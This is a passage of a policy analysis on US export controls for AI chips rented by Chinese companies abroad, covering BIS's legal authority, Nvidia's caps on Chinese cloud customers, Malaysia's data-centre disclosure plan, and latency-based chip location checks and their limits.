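BIS had previously advised cloud companies that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale cites this advice as a reason to doubt that BIS has legal authority for every part of the new rule. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud access, which suggests BIS thought it needed a new law.

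The rule is meant to avoid this difficulty by regulating the chips. It treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer of the hardware within a country, which BIS already regulates. That argument seems strongest when somebody is delivering new servers, and weaker when the chips stay in the same building with the same owner and only the tenant changes. An unusual announcement on BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) page attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale also sees as a sign of disagreement within the government.

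A separate dispute is over what a 2023 rule already covered. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this included chips in a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user. The National Law Review's first article objects that this was never explicit in the rule, and that Chinese companies and those renting to them had reason to think renting was legal.

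BIS's intervening guidance doesn't clearly support either side. In May 2025, BIS said that supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms was a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. That warning would be strange if such rentals already needed a licence, although the guidance also applied to smaller tenants. In May 2026, BIS said that the 2023 requirement still covered exports to companies with Chinese parents in places such as Singapore or Malaysia, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026). But that statement was about companies receiving chips, not companies renting them. BIS (2026) also said that, until further notice, the guidance didn't require genuine data-centre operators to stop using their chips.

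The dispute could make the new records less complete. BIS wants companies that broke the older rule to come forward, but a data centre that truthfully reports that a Chinese tenant has used 60% of its machines since 2024 may be admitting to two years of violations. It therefore has a reason to describe the tenant differently or end the lease before anyone asks.

Congress could settle the question of authority for future rentals. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, and the House has passed it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Senate had not approved it as of late November 2026. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

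### Nvidia's limits on Chinese tenants

Nvidia had reportedly set its own limit before the government acted. The Financial Times reported on 3 November 2026 that Nvidia had told cloud companies worldwide to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) notes that Nvidia had neither confirmed the instruction nor published it in writing. Its sales staff reportedly gave the instruction verbally, and it applied only to new contracts.

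Press reports differ on what this limit is a percentage of. Tom's Hardware describes it as 51% of services and TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* as 51% of revenue, while CNBC described a limit of 50% of a cloud company's graphics processors. A company could exceed the limit by one measure but not by another. For example, if a cloud company rents 600 older chips to Chinese customers at $2 an hour and 400 newer ones to other customers at $6, Chinese customers have 60% of the chips but provide only 33% of the revenue.

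The limit would still require cloud companies to calculate the Chinese share of their business, a figure the four major American providers declined to give ChinaTalk. But Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* relays a CNBC report that, since the November rule, some chip sellers have told specialised cloud companies to exclude Chinese customers altogether. A cloud company now has a commercial reason to report a Chinese share of zero. As with Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, a zero could mean that the customers left or that they found an intermediary.

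Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that some Asian cloud operators are offering their machines to American customers instead, and that rental prices for B300s fell about 7% in a month. If the operators find American customers, China's share of compute, measured by access, will fall.

### Malaysia's plan for data centres

Malaysia may soon collect information from data centres, at the other end of the supply chain. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres will have to disclose their graphics processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

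A data centre's reported server count and its power use would help check each other. If an operator reports importing and installing 1,000 servers with eight H100s each, the data centre should draw between 12 and 18 megawatts at full load, depending on its cooling. If it draws 6 megawatts, some of the servers may be missing, still in boxes or idle, and an inspector would know which building to visit. Power use is less helpful where a data centre also has ordinary servers.

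This information would help explain the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records, especially if data centres also had to list serial numbers and chips they had sent on. It would improve counts of chips at each site, but it wouldn't identify tenants unless Malaysia also asked for their names. Malaysia could collect that information for every data centre on its territory, including those with no American chips, which the US rule can't cover.

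### Measuring distance by timing

The simplest way to check a chip's location remotely is to measure how long it takes to answer a signal. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment along the route adds delays.

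A trusted server, called a landmark, would send the chip a random number. The chip would sign it with a secret key stored in its hardware and send it back. The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and the key prevents a different computer near the landmark from answering. A dishonest owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer than it is, because the signal can't travel faster than light.

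A landmark in Singapore could give these results for a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia:

| Round trip | Maximum distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | Singapore, southern Malaysia or nearby Indonesian islands |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | All of peninsular Malaysia and parts of several other countries, but not mainland China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Southeast Asia or southern China |

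The 10-millisecond reply rules out diversion to the Chinese mainland, because even Hainan, an island off its southern coast, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow connection in Johor could produce the 30-millisecond reply, so that reply isn't evidence of smuggling. A second landmark would help. For example, if the chip replied to one in Hong Kong within 4 milliseconds, it would have to be within 400 kilometres of Hong Kong, which would rule out Malaysia.

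Timing replies works better for ruling out distant countries than for choosing between neighbours. Even the 1-millisecond reply leaves three possible countries, so a table of chips by site would still require the data centre's address. Shenzhen borders Hong Kong, and it would be very hard to tell from timing which side of that border a chip was on.

The figure of 200 kilometres per millisecond also applies only to fibre. Radio and laser signals travel through air or space at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious analyst would take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In the Johor example, that limit still excludes mainland China.

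### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software monitors chips in data centres. Nvidia introduced it in late 2025 as an optional service that operators install themselves. Reuters reported at the time that Nvidia could estimate a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Tom's Hardware reports that Southeast Asian companies now have to use the software to become official Nvidia cloud partners. Operators that don't seek that status can still choose not to install it, and they may be the ones an investigator most wants to check.

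The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere unauthorised. Senators were still considering chip-tracking proposals in mid-November 2026, according to The Korea Times.

The US government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). A tracker can reveal a shipment's route, including stops missing from customs forms. But officials track shipments they already suspect, so the results can't be scaled up to a national total.

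A count based on location checks can miss chips that don't respond. Tom's Hardware reports that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If they are unplugged, none of them could respond to a signal, though they amount to about 600,000 H100e. A smuggler could also keep a cluster off the internet, as long as its users worked inside the building or carried data in and out.

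A count of the chips in a country should be a range, because some chips may not respond to location checks. Suppose companies have sold 10,000 chips for use in Malaysia. Checks confirm that 9,000 are there and 400 are elsewhere, and the other 600 don't respond. Malaysia then has between 9,000 and 9,600 of them. The 600 shouldn't all be counted as smuggled, since some may be in storage, under repair or without power.

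Security is a more serious objection to a compulsory system than timing accuracy. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could use a small computer in Johor to answer for a chip in Shenzhen, and the result would look genuine. Software that communicates with an outside server also gives attackers another possible way into the data centre. Limiting the software to reading and signing a random number would reduce this risk, while allowing it to switch chips off would make a successful attack far more damaging. Foreign customers might also reasonably worry that the US government could order Nvidia to use such a switch.

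Privacy depends mostly on what the software collects beyond the chip's identity and the few round-trip times needed for a location check. Data on power draw and workload could reveal when a company is training a model or how fast its business is growing. Anyone who obtained this data could use it for more than export control. In October 2026, an exposed monitoring tool let outsiders link 32 restricted B300 chips to China Telecom, according to The Vanguard USA. The case is encouraging for investigators, but it also shows how easily operational data can leak. A government could limit this risk by having landmarks record only whether a chip is within its permitted area and delete the exact timings.

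### The same location with a different tenant

Now suppose that none of these problems exists. Every chip always answers, nobody can steal a key, and the location is accurate to the metre. A Malaysian operator has 2,000 chips in Johor and changes tenants in March:

| | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Verified site | Johor | Johor |
| Owner | Malaysian | Malaysian |
| Tenant | American | Chinese |

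The location check gives the same correct result in both months. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government has said the Chinese AI developer Moonshot used Blackwell chips through a facility in Thailand. A perfect location check would have correctly placed those chips in Thailand but would not have shown that Moonshot was using them.

Checking a buyer's parent company doesn't show whether the chips have moved since the sale. A supplier can correctly report that it sold 2,000 chips to an American company for use in Malaysia, but that report won't show if half of them are later flown elsewhere. Analysts need records of both parent company and location, and a way to tell when two records describe the same chips. The required monthly reports include the product and quantity but apparently not serial numbers. Adding serial numbers would let BIS match a chip's sale to its later location checks.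 Matching the chip to a tenant would require the cloud operator to record which chips each customer used and when.
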